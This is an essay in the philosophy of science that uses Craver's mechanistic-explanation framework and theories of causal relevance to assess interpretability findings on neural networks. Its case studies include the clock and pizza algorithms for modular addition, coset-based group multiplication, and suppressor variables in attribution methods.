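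*When mechanistic models explain* (Craver, 2006) defines the three grades more fully. A how-possibly model is a loosely constrained conjecture about the mechanism behind a phenomenon, and its author may not know whether the parts exist or could do what the model requires. A how-plausibly model is more or less consistent with what is known about the parts, their activities and their organisation. A how-actually model describes the parts, activities and organisation that in fact produce the phenomenon. For example, two sticks marked with logarithmic scales can multiply numbers, but most people don't multiply that way. Plausibility depends on the available evidence, so a model can stop being plausible when the evidence changes. Watson's holes were plausible in 1954 but not a few years later, although the way cells make proteins hadn't changed.

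Craver's separate scale for completeness runs from a mechanism sketch, which has gaps, to an ideally complete description. Some authors mark the gaps with question marks or black boxes, but others hide them behind what Craver calls filler terms, such as "encode", "represent", "process" and "inhibit". These words are harmless as placeholders, but they mislead when people forget that nobody has yet said what the encoding or inhibiting consists of. Wang and colleagues' label "S-Inhibition Heads", from their circuit for the Mary sentence, would be a filler term if they had not also shown that these heads steer later attention away from the repeated name.

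How complete an account is does not determine whether it describes what the network actually does. The claim that some attention heads make later heads attend less to the repeated name is a sketch, but as far as anyone knows it is true of GPT-2 small. A ten-line program that finds the name occurring once has no gaps, but it is almost certainly not how GPT-2 small picks the name.

### A model that predicted almost everything

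Craver's main example is the model of the action potential that Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published in 1952. Their equations predict the shape, size and speed of the pulse, the recovery period after it, and much else. The term for the current of sodium ions contains *m*³*h*, which a reader can interpret as the probability that three "activation" particles have moved into place in the cell membrane while no "inactivation" particle blocks the way.

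Hodgkin and Huxley had such particles tentatively in mind, but wrote that "the success of the equations is no evidence in favour of the mechanism". Equations of a very different form would probably have fitted the data equally well, and their only reason for using two variables for sodium instead of one was that it made the curves easier to fit. Craver concludes that the equations for these variables described how the membrane's permeability changes without explaining why; the particles were at most a how-possibly sketch.

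Biologists later replaced the particles with ion channels, which are proteins that open and close. For years the word "channel" was itself a filler term, and senior scientists at meetings asked anyone who used it to declare that it had no mechanistic implications. Craver draws from this history a list of marks by which to tell real parts from useful fictions:

- A real part has a stable cluster of properties.
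- Researchers can detect it with several independent methods.
- They can use it to change other things.
- It exists under the conditions that the explanation is about, and not only in contrived experiments.
- It is relevant to the phenomenon.

Ion channels eventually met all of these conditions. Biochemists isolated and sequenced them, recorded from them one at a time, blocked them with drugs, and mutated them.

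Craver also recommends looking at a mechanism's by-products. When a sodium channel opens, a very small charge moves across the membrane. This "gating charge" apparently plays no role in the electrical activity of nerve cells, but any correct model of the channel has to account for it. Two models that predict the same pulse may predict different by-products, and researchers can then measure these to choose between the models.

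### Matching a model to its target

In 2011 David Kaplan and Craver turned these ideas into the model-to-mechanism mapping requirement, or 3M. It is the source of the ontic norm that a model's variables must correspond to the parts of the mechanism, and the dependencies among the variables to the causal relations among those parts. To meet 3M, an account of GPT-2 small that uses the rule "remove any name that occurs twice" must identify which activations stand for the list of names, and changing those activations must affect the output as changing the list would.

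Cao and Yamins (2021), in *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, think that 3M is right in spirit but says too little about abstraction. They ask whether neural networks explain the primate visual system, so the network is their model and the brain is their target. Critics object that the units of a network leave out most of what real neurons do. Cao and Yamins reply that experimenters do too, for instance when they record only average firing rates. Cao and Yamins add two conditions to 3M and call the result 3M++.

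One condition is that the model must be "runnable", meaning that it produces the behaviour when given new inputs of the kind the real system receives. A diagram of boxes and arrows may not meet this condition, because it can hide a gap that would stop a program from running. For example, a model that treated each brain area as a single unit could not recognise objects from pixels, so a runnable model of object recognition needs more detail.

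The other condition concerns how the model is compared with its target. No two monkeys have neurons that match one to one, so neuroscientists use systematic transformations to predict activity in one animal's brain from activity in another's. Cao and Yamins propose allowing the same kind of transformation between a model and a brain. Interpretability researchers face a similar problem, because two networks trained on the same task from different random starting weights don't have matching neurons either.

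Running a model tests whether it is complete enough to produce the behaviour, which concerns Craver's scale of sketches. It does not show that the target works in the same way, since a slide rule and an electronic calculator can reach the same product by different means. Only the mapping between model and target bears on that. Colaço, Poldrack and colleagues, including Craver, add in *Do DNNs explain the visual system?* that modellers must say which properties of a model they attribute to the target. A mismatch in one of those properties is a serious objection. A difference between the number of units in a layer and the number of neurons in a brain area is not, because nobody who models vision with a network claims that the two numbers match.

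### More detail does not make an account actual

A general account of a phenomenon may be how-actually while more detailed accounts of it are still only how-possibly. *How the Tiger Bush Got Its Stripes* (Bokulich 2014) argues that philosophers have paid too little attention to how abstractly scientists frame the phenomenon they want to explain. Tiger bush is vegetation that grows in regular bands across dry land. Scientists may have good grounds for thinking that the bands form because plants help their near neighbours and compete with distant ones for water, but still be unsure which of several detailed models describes the plants and soil in a given place. Filling in details therefore does not necessarily turn a how-possibly account into a how-actually one, although Kaplan encouraged that view when he wrote that a "more accurate and detailed" model explains better (quoted in Bokulich 2017,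 *Models and Explanation*).

Craver's two scales already allow for a detailed account to be false, because they separate completeness from truth. Bokulich's point still corrects the common habit of treating detail as a sign of truth, since each added detail is another claim that could be false.

Other philosophers deny that how-possibly accounts are only unconfirmed explanations. *How to Explain How-Possibly* argues that explaining how something is possible does more than show that it is possible or describe a way it might come about. Verreault-Julien (2019), in *Understanding does not depend on (causal) explanation*, holds that theoretical models can give understanding even when they do not explain in the strict sense. This seems right about possibility. Showing how a small transformer could do arithmetic with rotations teaches us something about transformers, even if no trained transformer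 does so. But a claim about a particular network is a claim about what its weights do, and a possible procedure is only a candidate explanation of that.

### Addition on a clock

Modular addition is the standard test case because the task is simple enough for researchers to state rival procedures exactly. To add modulo 113, one adds two numbers and keeps the remainder after dividing by 113, much as one adds hours on a clock face. For example, 60 + 70 gives 17. One can infer little about the method from correct answers, because a program could produce them by looking up all 12,769 sums in a table, or by adding normally and subtracting 113 whenever the total is 113 or more.

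Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on about 30% of these sums. For a long time the network could do only the sums it had trained on, and then it learned to do the rest. This success rules out a table of the training answers but is consistent with any general procedure. The researchers examined the weights and activations and arrived at a procedure nobody had programmed in. Let *w* = 2π*k*/113 for some whole number *k*.

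1. Represent each input *a* by cos(*wa*) and sin(*wa*), which are the coordinates of a point on a circle.
2. Combine the two inputs using cos(*w*(*a*+*b*)) = cos(*wa*)cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*)sin(*wb*), and the matching identity for the sine.
3. Give each possible answer *c* the score cos(*w*(*a*+*b*−*c*)), add up these scores for several values of *k*, and choose the answer with the highest total.

For 60 + 70 with *k* = 14, the number 60 is at 156.1° on the circle and 70 is at 242.1°. Their cosines are −0.91 and −0.47, and their sines are 0.41 and −0.88. The identity gives 0.43 + 0.36 = 0.79, which is the cosine of 38.2°, the angle for 17.

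The right answer, 17, therefore scores cos(0) = 1, but 25 scores 0.998 because moving eight numbers along goes almost exactly once around the circle. Using several circles solves this problem. Nanda and colleagues' main network used five, with *k* equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, 17 scores a total of 5 and 25 scores only 1.4.

Some of their evidence is much stronger than the rest. The network's representations of the input numbers consisted almost entirely of waves at a few frequencies. This counts against ordinary addition followed by subtraction, which doesn't use waves, but it shows only what the network represents. Later in the network, 433 of the 512 MLP neurons each depended mostly on a single frequency, and the formula in step 3 accounted for 95% of the variance in the logits. These findings show that the quantities the procedure requires appear where it requires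 them. The interventions gave stronger evidence. Removing the five key frequencies ruined the network's performance, whereas removing the others did not. When they replaced the activity of the 433 neurons with the values given by the formulas, accuracy did not change. With this result, the procedure had passed a test of explanatory faithfulness and not just a comparison of outputs.

Step 2 of the account requires the network to multiply, but each neuron in the MLP only takes a weighted sum of its inputs and sets negative results to zero. Nanda and colleagues showed that the products were present but not how such neurons compute them, so "multiply" was what Craver calls a filler term.

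### The pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found that some networks combine the two inputs differently. They called Nanda and colleagues' procedure the clock and the other the pizza. The pizza procedure averages the two points on the circle. The midpoint between 60 and 70 lies in the direction 199.1°, half the sum of their angles (398.2°). Later steps can work out the answer from that direction without first multiplying the coordinates of one input by those of the other.

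The pizza procedure gives an answer *c* the score |cos(*w*(*a*−*b*)/2)| × cos(*w*(*a*+*b*−*c*)). The second factor is the clock's score. The first factor is the distance of the midpoint from the centre of the circle, which depends on how far apart the inputs are. For example, 60 + 70 and 63 + 67 both equal 130, but with *k* = 14 the first factor is 0.73 for 60 + 70 and only 0.01 for 63 + 67, because 63 and 67 are almost opposite each other on the circle. Other frequencies have to make up for the weak signal. The clock procedure gives the two sums identical scores.

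Both procedures give the right answers, so accuracy cannot distinguish them. The extra factor resembles the gating charge. It doesn't affect the choice of answer, but a correct account of the network has to include it. Zhong and colleagues therefore measured how far the logits depended on the difference between the inputs, and compared the network's sensitivity to small changes in each of its two inputs. The two sensitivities should match if the network averages the inputs, but usually not if it multiplies them. Their average similarity was about 99% in a network whose attention was fixed to be uniform and about 33% in one with ordinary attention. Zhong and colleagues concluded that the first network used the pizza procedure and the second the clock, and that other networks ran several procedures in parallel.

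*Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) then filled in the missing step for pizza networks by showing that the MLP approximates an integral. Each neuron contributes the area of one thin rectangle under a curve, and the total area is the cosine the network needs. This moved the account from a sketch towards a complete description. It also made the account easier to refute, because it now includes a prediction of what each neuron should contribute.

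Two papers from 2025 have reopened the question of whether there were ever two procedures. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the various networks all implement one abstract algorithm, an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which says how to recover a number from its remainders after division by several smaller numbers. Each frequency in the network narrows the answer to a set of roughly equivalent candidates, and several frequencies together single out one. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, studied all the neurons at a given frequency as a group, across hundreds of trained circuits. They found that networks with uniform attention and networks with learned attention form equivalent shapes,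 and they conclude that the clock and the pizza are not distinct circuits.

The two sides may partly be answering different questions, since networks can share an abstract algorithm and still differ in how strongly their logits depend on the difference between the inputs. But the history fits Bokulich's point well. The abstract claim, that these networks place numbers on a few circles and output the answer on which the circles agree, has survived every study since 2023, so there is a good case for calling it a how-actually explanation. Researchers have kept revising the more detailed claims about how the two points on each circle combine.

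### Representations or cosets?

Modular addition is an example of a group, which is a set with a rule for combining any two members into a third. The rule must meet certain conditions, such as being reversible. Another group, S₅, consists of the 120 ways of rearranging five objects, combined by carrying out one rearrangement after another. Researchers have trained networks to predict the result, and two teams gave conflicting accounts of how the networks do it.

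Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, generalised the clock using representations. A representation assigns a matrix to every member of a group so that multiplying the matrices corresponds to combining the members. On their account, the network turns the inputs *a* and *b* into matrices and multiplies them. It then scores each answer *c* by multiplying the result by the inverse of *c*'s matrix and adding up the numbers on the diagonal. The total is highest when *c* is correct, because the matrices then cancel to give the identity. For modular addition the matrices are rotations, and the total is 2cos(*w*(*a*+*b*−*c*)), which is twice the clock's score.

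In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) studied networks with one hidden layer trained on S₅ and on S₆, the corresponding group for six objects. In their account, the neurons keep track of cosets, the equal-sized blocks into which a smaller group divides a larger one, and no matrix multiplication is needed. For instance, the 120 rearrangements in S₅ fall into five blocks of 24 according to where they send object 5.

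A neuron can check whether doing *b* and then *a* sends object 5 to place 1 without multiplying anything. The network assigns a different number to each of the five places. The neuron adds the number of the place where *b* sends object 5, and subtracts the number of the place from which *a* moves an object to place 1. The result is zero only if the two places are the same, which means object 5 ends up in place 1. Enough of these checks identify the answer.

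Much of the evidence for the matrix account also fits the coset account. Chughtai and colleagues broke the network's internal quantities down into components belonging to different representations and found that only a few mattered. But a quantity that depends only on where object 5 goes can take just five values, and it always breaks down into a constant and a component from one four-dimensional representation. A neuron that only tracks cosets would therefore look the same in this analysis as one that works with that representation. This evidence rules out many procedures, but it doesn't rule out the coset account, which was the most important rival.

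### Proving accuracy from an explanation

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying and Verifying Mechanistic Interpretations*, tried to settle the question by asking what each account allows someone to prove about a network. The most direct way to prove how accurate a network is on S₅ is to run it on all 14,400 pairs of inputs, which gives an exact result but requires no understanding of how the network works. An explanation should make a shorter proof possible. They described an idealised network with exactly the claimed structure and calculated the margin by which its logit for the correct answer exceeds the others. They then calculated how much the real network's logits could differ from the idealised ones. Wherever the margin is larger than the largest possible difference, the real network must be correct.

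The method checks the explanation against the network's weights. If the weights lack the claimed structure, the possible departure is large and the proof guarantees little or nothing. The guarantee is about outputs, but a strong guarantee is also evidence about the network's internals.

Their account combines the two earlier ones. They found that the networks do use representations, but that within each one the neurons rely on a small set of vectors that the group's matrices permute. Keeping track of which vector goes where amounts to keeping track of cosets. From this account they derived a proof that takes about a third of the time of the exhaustive check. For 45% of the networks they trained on S₅, the proof guarantees an accuracy of at least 95%. They could not obtain a useful guarantee from either earlier account alone.

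For that 45%, this is better evidence of a how-actually account than any ablation, because the proof covers every input and allows for every weight. It is less decisive against the earlier accounts, because a failure to find a proof might only mean that an account is a sketch that leaves too much unspecified, rather than false. Wu and colleagues' results suggest this, since they kept elements of both accounts. For the remaining 55% of networks, either the explanation is wrong or the bound is too loose, and the proof doesn't show which. A threefold speedup is also modest for a network whose structure researchers claim to understand.

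### The same dispute in language models

Nobody has produced a comparable proof for a large language model, where it is harder to choose between procedures. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied three mid-sized models, GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They found that the models represent numbers on a helix, which combines several circles with a straight line, and proposed that the models add using a version of the clock procedure. Patching experiments supported the claim that the models use the helix. But Kantamneni and Tegmark acknowledge that they don't know exactly how the models compute the helix of the sum from the helices of the two inputs.

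*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) had described closely related models quite differently, as using a "bag of heuristics". In that account, individual neurons respond to simple patterns, such as a result that falls within a certain range, and their many weak contributions add up to the right answer. The two accounts may be compatible, since neurons that read a number off a helix could look like a collection of heuristics when examined one at a time. The helix itself has fairly good causal support so far, but the clock procedure in these models is closer to a how-plausibly explanation.

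### Methods from the life sciences

*Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* (Kästner and Crook, 2024) argues that researchers should investigate complex networks as biologists investigate organisms. The paper criticizes what it calls the divide-and-conquer strategy, in which researchers develop many separate methods and match each one to a particular kind of user and question. A method that highlights influential parts of an input may serve its purpose well, but Kästner and Crook think that no collection of such isolated results will show how a trained network works as a whole.

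They recommend "coordinated discovery strategies". Researchers break a behaviour down into simpler functions (decomposition), assign each function to a part of the system (localisation), test these assignments by manipulating the parts, and revise them based on the results. They may also rebuild the system from what they have learned (recomposition). Above all, each finding should constrain the next, and researchers should combine several sources of evidence and actively try to rule out rival accounts.

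One example is the work of Olah, Cammarata and colleagues on InceptionV1, an image classifier. They identified neurons that respond to curves and traced their connections back through five layers, a circuit with about 50,000 parameters. Early neurons detect simple oriented edges, later ones combine these into lines, and still later ones combine lines into curves. The team generated images that strongly activate each neuron, and also checked its responses to natural photographs. These results left open the possibility that the neurons detect a limited set of curved objects rather than curves in general. The team tested this with artificial images that varied a curve's colour and filling, and found that the neurons' responses did not depend on either. Finally, one of the researchers set the weights of a curve-detecting network by hand, following the same design, and found that it responded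 to images much as the original did.

Kästner and Crook regard this last step as what the philosopher Deborah Mayo calls a severe test, one that the hypothesis would probably have failed if it were false. That may be too generous. The rebuilt circuit shows that the proposed design is sufficient, much as a runnable model does for Cao and Yamins, but the clock and the pizza show that different designs can give matching results. The test was still fairly severe in this case because the researcher had taken the design from the trained weights, so the match was between internal steps as well as responses. A hand-built network designed without looking inside InceptionV1 would, like the slide rule, have shown only how the work could be done.

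In *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, Rabiza (2024) sets out the same three activities and treats recomposition as optional. He emphasizes choosing the right parts more, and notes that these are often not single neurons. The studies of modular addition support him. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues reached a different conclusion from Zhong and colleagues largely because they treated all the neurons at one frequency as a single part.

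Large networks may not divide into parts with distinct functions. Kästner and Crook reply to this objection that decomposability comes in degrees, and that only serious attempts can reveal how decomposable a given network is. They also think such attempts have better prospects than in neuroscience, because researchers have complete access to the network. This access helps researchers compare two rival accounts they already have, as with the clock and the pizza, but it helps less with a rival that nobody has thought of. The coset account did not exist when Chughtai and colleagues published theirs, so they could not have designed an experiment specifically to exclude it.

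## What makes a feature or component relevant to an explanation?

A true account of a network can still cite things that are irrelevant to the behaviour in question. One well-known example of this failure is explaining that a man did not get pregnant because he took birth control pills. Another is explaining that salt dissolved in water because someone had cast a spell on it, and all hexed salt dissolves in water. The salt argument seems to meet Hempel's conditions, as *Scientific Explanation* sets them out, since "all hexed salt dissolves in water" has no exceptions and the conclusion does not follow without it. Similarly, a proposed circuit could include an attention head that is active on every test sentence but contributes nothing to the answer.

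Salmon first tried to exclude such cases with statistics. A factor C is statistically relevant to an outcome E within a group A if P(E | A and C) differs from P(E | A). Christopher Hitchcock recounts that men who take the pills get pregnant exactly as often as men who don't, and that hexing does not change how often salt dissolves, so the test excludes both factors. But it also counts some irrelevant factors as relevant. A storm is more probable when a barometer falls, yet *Phenomenological Laws and Mechanistic Explanations* (Siegel and Craver, 2023) points out that the storm would come even if someone smashed every barometer. By 1984 Salmon had concluded that explanatory relevance is causal and that statistical relations alone could not capture it.

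### Changing one thing and holding the rest fixed

James Woodward's interventionism defines causal relevance in terms of experiments that someone could in principle perform. As Millière and Buckner put it in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, X is a direct cause of Y if and only if some possible intervention on X would change Y, or the probabilities of Y's values, while all other variables in the system stay fixed. On this view, a good explanation lets people work out how the outcome would have differed under other conditions. A barometer does not cause a storm, because smashing it would not stop the storm. Similarly, a hex placed on salt does not cause the salt to dissolve in water, because the salt would still dissolve if the hex were lifted.

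The definition suits networks unusually well because a researcher can overwrite one activation and hold the others at their recorded values. Whether a cause is direct depends on which variables the account includes. In Wang and colleagues' circuit for the Mary sentence, the S-Inhibition Heads affect the answer by influencing the Name Mover Heads. Holding the Name Mover Heads fixed would block this effect, so the S-Inhibition Heads are only indirect causes of "Mary" along this route.

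But the definition is also too broad for neural networks. Most activations have some path to the logits, and many could probably change the output from "Mary" to "John" if set to an extreme value, even one they never approach on ordinary text. To explain ordinary runs, a researcher has to restrict interventions to values the activation normally takes, and report the size of the effect as well as its existence.

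Imbert (2013), in *Relevance, Not Invariance, Explanatoriness, Not Manipulability*, argues that Woodward's account of relevance is unsatisfactory for another reason. Woodward measures the depth of an explanation by the range of conditions under which its generalisation holds. Imbert would measure it by the range of circumstances that the explanation identifies as leaving the outcome unchanged. The salt example suggests why this might help. "Hexed salt dissolves when someone puts it in water" correctly predicts what happens when the salt is put in water or kept dry, so it is useful for manipulation even though it mentions the hex. "Salt dissolves in water, hexed or not" is a better explanation because it identifies the hex as irrelevant.

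### Removing whatever makes no difference

Michael Strevens defines explanation partly by the removal of irrelevant factors. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, his procedure starts with true statements about the causes of an event. One must be able to derive from them that the event happened, and the steps of the derivation must mirror the causal process. One then deletes every statement the derivation doesn't need, and weakens the others as far as possible while the conclusion still follows.

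A full physical description of a rock hitting a window determines where every splinter of glass lands. To explain only why the window shattered, we can leave out most of that description and say something like "a heavy enough rock hit the glass fast enough". A factor can also be irrelevant to an explanation even if it constantly influences the system. The Montreal Review's *Depth*, an article on Strevens's book of the same name, gives the example of collisions between gas molecules, which make no difference to whether the gas obeys Boyle's law relating pressure and volume.

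Weakening needs a limit, because "a rock or a sonic boom hit the window" is weaker still and also entails that the window shattered. Strevens therefore requires cohesion: the processes a statement covers must be physically similar. He calls the result an explanatory kernel and, according to the review of *Depth* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, holds that everything in a kernel makes a difference to the event.

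Strevens's account can count a component as relevant even when ablating it alone suggests that it isn't. Suppose that two attention heads each add 2 to the gap between the logits of "Mary" and "John", and that the rest of the model subtracts 0.44, for a total of 3.56. Ablating either head leaves a gap of 1.56, so the model still prefers "Mary" and neither head seems to matter. But the preference follows from the fact that one head adds 2 and everything else together subtracts less than 2. This derivation works with either head, so both would count as relevant on Strevens's account. If we instead want to explain why the gap is exactly 3.56, ablating either head alone is enough to show that it matters.

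### Parts and wholes

Siegel and Craver distinguish etiological explanations, which cite what came before a phenomenon, from constitutive explanations, which cite the parts of a system and how they work together. If a balloon pops because Anna heated it with a hair dryer, the ideal gas law helps to explain the popping etiologically, since it relates the temperature of the gas to its pressure and volume. But a constitutive explanation of why gases expand when heated has to mention molecules, because the gas law only restates what needs explaining.

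The same difference arises for the Mary sentence. "The model picks the name that occurs once" helps explain why the model answered "Mary" this time, given that "John" occurred twice, but not why it follows that rule. Siegel and Craver compare such answers to the claim that a sleeping pill works because it has a "dormitive virtue".

Woodward's definition was designed for etiological explanation, and applying it to parts and wholes takes extra work. Siegel and Craver imagine interventions involving a brain region and the ability to complete a memory from a prompt. Engaging the ability may activate the region only because the region is downstream of the parts that produce the ability, and removing the region may abolish the ability only because the surgery makes neighbouring tissue swell. Both effects are real, but neither shows that the region is part of the mechanism.

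Craver's proposal, which he published in 2007, is mutual manipulability. A component is relevant to what a mechanism does if it meets three conditions:

- The component is part of the mechanism.
- Intervening on the component's activity would change what the mechanism does.
- Intervening on what the mechanism does would change the component's activity.

A researcher can test whether an attention head is relevant in two ways, first by ablating the head to see whether the model's answers change, and then by giving the model sentences with and without a repeated name to see whether the head's activity changes. A merely downstream component fails the first test because ablating it does not change the answers. A component that the model needs for all text fails the second test if its activity is the same whatever the task.

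Critics object to the third condition. Woodward requires that an intervention on X affect Y only through X. But a whole consists of its parts, so any intervention on the whole directly changes some of its parts. This makes it impossible to separate the whole's effect on a part from the intervention's own effect. It is also doubtful that wholes cause changes in their parts at all.

In 2021 Craver, Stuart Glennan and Mark Povich replied by basing relevance on causal betweenness. A part is relevant if it lies on a causal path from the mechanism's input to its output. When experimenters "intervene on the whole", they are really manipulating the input. Siegel and Craver say philosophers are still debating which account of constitutive relevance works, but betweenness fits networks well. The prompt is distinct from the attention heads and comes before them, so changing a name in it is an ordinary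 intervention with ordinary effects. But nearly every component of a transformer lies between the prompt and the output, so betweenness, like Woodward's definition, needs some measure of how much each component contributes.

### More relevant detail

In a 2020 paper, Craver and David Kaplan argued that, other things being equal, adding detail makes a mechanistic explanation more complete, and so better, only if the detail is relevant to the chosen contrast. They rejected the view, which some philosophers have attributed to Craver, that more detail always improves such an explanation. Siegel and Craver similarly say that mapping a model's variables onto the mechanism requires some information about how the mechanism works, but not every detail.

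The choice of contrast can change which components belong in the explanation. Suppose that three components contribute these amounts to three logits:

| Component | "Mary" | "John" | "the" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention head A | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| MLP B | 6 | 6 | 1 |
| MLP C | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 11 | 8 | 3 |

Head A accounts for the entire gap of 3 between "Mary" and "John". MLP B is irrelevant to that contrast, but it supplies 5 of the 8 points by which "Mary" beats "the". MLP C raises all three logits equally, so it is irrelevant to both contrasts and, if it does the same for all other tokens, even to the probability of "Mary". It is relevant only to why the logit of "Mary" is 11. A paper that reports head A as "the circuit for predicting the name" would correctly explain why the model prefers "Mary" to "John", but would leave out most of why it prefers "Mary" to "the".

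A contrast also helps settle how far down an explanation should go. Heads consist of weights, and the computer stores the weights in transistors. If the same weights produce "Mary" on a different chip, then facts about the transistors are irrelevant to why the model output "Mary" rather than "John". Facts about the weights inside head A are relevant, so leaving them out is a gap under Craver and Kaplan's norm. Strevens allows an explanation to leave out more, because scientists may treat some parts of a system as a "framework", presupposing that these parts do what they do and explaining the rest. Wang and colleagues treated the MLPs roughly this way when they left them intact.

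Critics such as Robert Batterman and Collin Rice argue that leaving out details can make an explanation better. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, Craver answers that an ideally complete explanation would often be unwieldy and that scientists have legitimate practical reasons to omit details. Much of the dispute disappears once both sides exclude irrelevant details. They still disagree about relevant details that make an explanation harder to use. Craver considers omitting these a practical convenience, whereas his critics think it can improve the explanation itself.

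### Relevant to the model, unrelated to the disease

Which features are relevant depends on what is being explained, even for a model that only adds or subtracts two numbers. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formal notions of explanation correctness*, discuss suppressor variables, which are inputs that improve a prediction although they have no statistical association with its target. In their example, a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure changes with age, so a model may need a patient's age to predict the disease from a blood pressure reading.

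To put numbers on this, measure blood pressure relative to the average. Illness adds 1 and health subtracts 1, while old age adds 1 and youth subtracts 1. Blood pressure is then signal plus noise, and age, coded as 1 or −1, is the noise alone. Suppose that the four kinds of patient are equally common:

| Patient | Blood pressure | Age | Blood pressure minus age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ill, old | 2 | 1 | 1 |
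| Ill, young | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Well, old | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Well, young | −2 | −1 | −1 |

Half of the old patients are ill and so are half of the young ones, so age alone doesn't predict illness. Blood pressure alone can't determine whether a patient with a reading of 0 is ill. The best linear model subtracts age from blood pressure and is always right. Its weights are equal in size, 1 for blood pressure and −1 for age.

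A suppressor can even get the larger weight in absolute value. In another of Haufe and colleagues' examples, both inputs contain noise, with standard deviations *s*₁ and *s*₂ and a correlation of *c*, and only the first input contains signal. The best weight for the second input is −*cs*₁/*s*₂ times the weight for the first. If the noise variances are 0.8 and 0.5 and the correlation is 0.8, the weights are about 0.70 and −0.71.

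Many popular attribution methods give importance to suppressors. Haufe and colleagues list gradient-based scores, the scoring methods LIME and SHAP, and counterfactual explanations, which identify changes to the input that would change the output. The usual checks do not expose the problem. If someone replaces every patient's age with 0, the model can no longer classify the patients whose blood pressure is 0. Its accuracy falls, which seems to confirm the attribution.

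Haufe and colleagues conclude that these methods cannot reliably validate a model against expert knowledge, discover new associations or identify what to change in the world. A doctor who learns that age was "important" might wrongly infer that the disease is more common among older people. Similarly, a high score for gender does not show that a model favours one gender, since the model may be removing the effect of gender from another input. They want researchers to define a question before designing a method to answer it. They also cite earlier proposals that an important feature must at least have a statistical association with the target.

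Their criticism mainly concerns what the inputs reveal about the target, here the disease. If we want to explain the model's output instead, a method that gave age no credit would be wrong. The inputs for the two patients with a blood pressure of 0 differ only in age, and the model classifies the young one as ill and the old one as well. Age is therefore a direct cause of the output by Woodward's definition. But age and the output are not statistically associated across the four patients, so Salmon's early test would have missed this cause, in addition to admitting the barometer.

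Haufe and colleagues also extend part of their criticism to the model. They argue that no one can change age in the real world without also changing blood pressure, and that changing both together doesn't change this model's output. Changing the age input alone, they say, creates data unlike any the process would generate, which tells us little about the model. This is right for the old, ill patient, since no young patient in the table has a blood pressure of 2. It doesn't hold for the young, ill patient, because changing that patient's age input gives the same inputs as the old, healthy patient's and flips the model's answer. Their case against bare importance scores is more convincing. A score of −1 for age could mean that age is evidence of health, whereas "the model subtracts the part of blood pressure that is due to age" explains what the input is for.

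### Information that a network does not use

A probe for illness would learn nothing from the age input, even though the model needs it. Conversely, a probe can find information in a network that the network does not need. Under a mild assumption, *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) proves that a language model's activations for words in context contain exactly as much information about a linguistic property as the original sentence does. A sufficiently powerful probe could therefore recover the property from the activations whenever it could recover it from the sentence, whether or not the model uses it. Millière and Buckner compare probing to reading a word from the ripples made by block letters dropped into a pond. Someone with the right equipment might be able to do this, but the pond does not represent the word.

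Some philosophers accept less demanding conditions for representation. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) uses probes of Othello-GPT, a model trained on the board game Othello, as its main example. It argues that if representing something just means carrying information about it, nothing in particular stops language models from representing the world. Even if this is correct, such a representation need not be relevant to anything the model does.

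Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, offers a stricter standard with three criteria: information, use in performing a particular task, and the possibility of misrepresentation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi later adopted these criteria for features.

A successful probe is enough to show that activations meet the information criterion. The information that activations *h* carry about a property *Z* is I(*Z*; *h*) = H(*Z*) − H(*Z* | *h*), the uncertainty about *Z* minus the uncertainty that remains once *h* is known. A probe's average error in bits cannot be lower than this remaining uncertainty. If a property has two equally likely values, the initial uncertainty is 1 bit, so a probe with an average error of 0.1 bits proves that the activations carry at least 0.9 bits of information about the property.

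The use criterion requires an intervention that changes the activation so that probes for the property become less certain, while the outputs of probes for other properties barely change. Harding wants this to hold for every successful probe that might resemble how the later layers read the activation. The model's output must then get worse in a way that fits the property. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 99% to "is" and 1% to "are" after "the man with the children". If erasing information about whether the subject is singular moves both to 50%, the model was using that information. If the model instead switches to "was" at 99% and "were" at 1%, the intervention has disturbed something else, since the verb is still singular.

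A feature can pass the information criterion and fail the use criterion. Suppose a probe can always tell from the activations at the end of the Mary sentence whether Mary and John went to a store or a park. If erasing only this information leaves the gap between "Mary" and "John" unchanged, the model does not use it to choose the name. The model might still use it to answer "Where did they go?"

Harding ties use to a task, so the same activations can represent the place for one task and not for another. *Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that claims about representation then become less general and so less explanatory. The objection has some force if the aim is to list everything a model represents. But tying representation to a task helps in judging relevance, because whether the place belongs in an explanation depends on the answer being explained.

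Harding includes misrepresentation to explain errors. She imagines that the language model BERT wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical, and that a researcher thinks this is because the model treats "waltzes" as a verb. To test this, the researcher would shift the activation until the probes classify the word as a noun, again leaving other properties unchanged. If the researcher is right, BERT should then assign a higher probability to the sentence being grammatical. *Representation in large language models* rejects this criterion too, arguing that representation and misrepresentation explain nothing by themselves. But the experiment is still useful for showing which property the later layers treat an activation as encoding, whether or not misrepresentation is part of the definition of representation.

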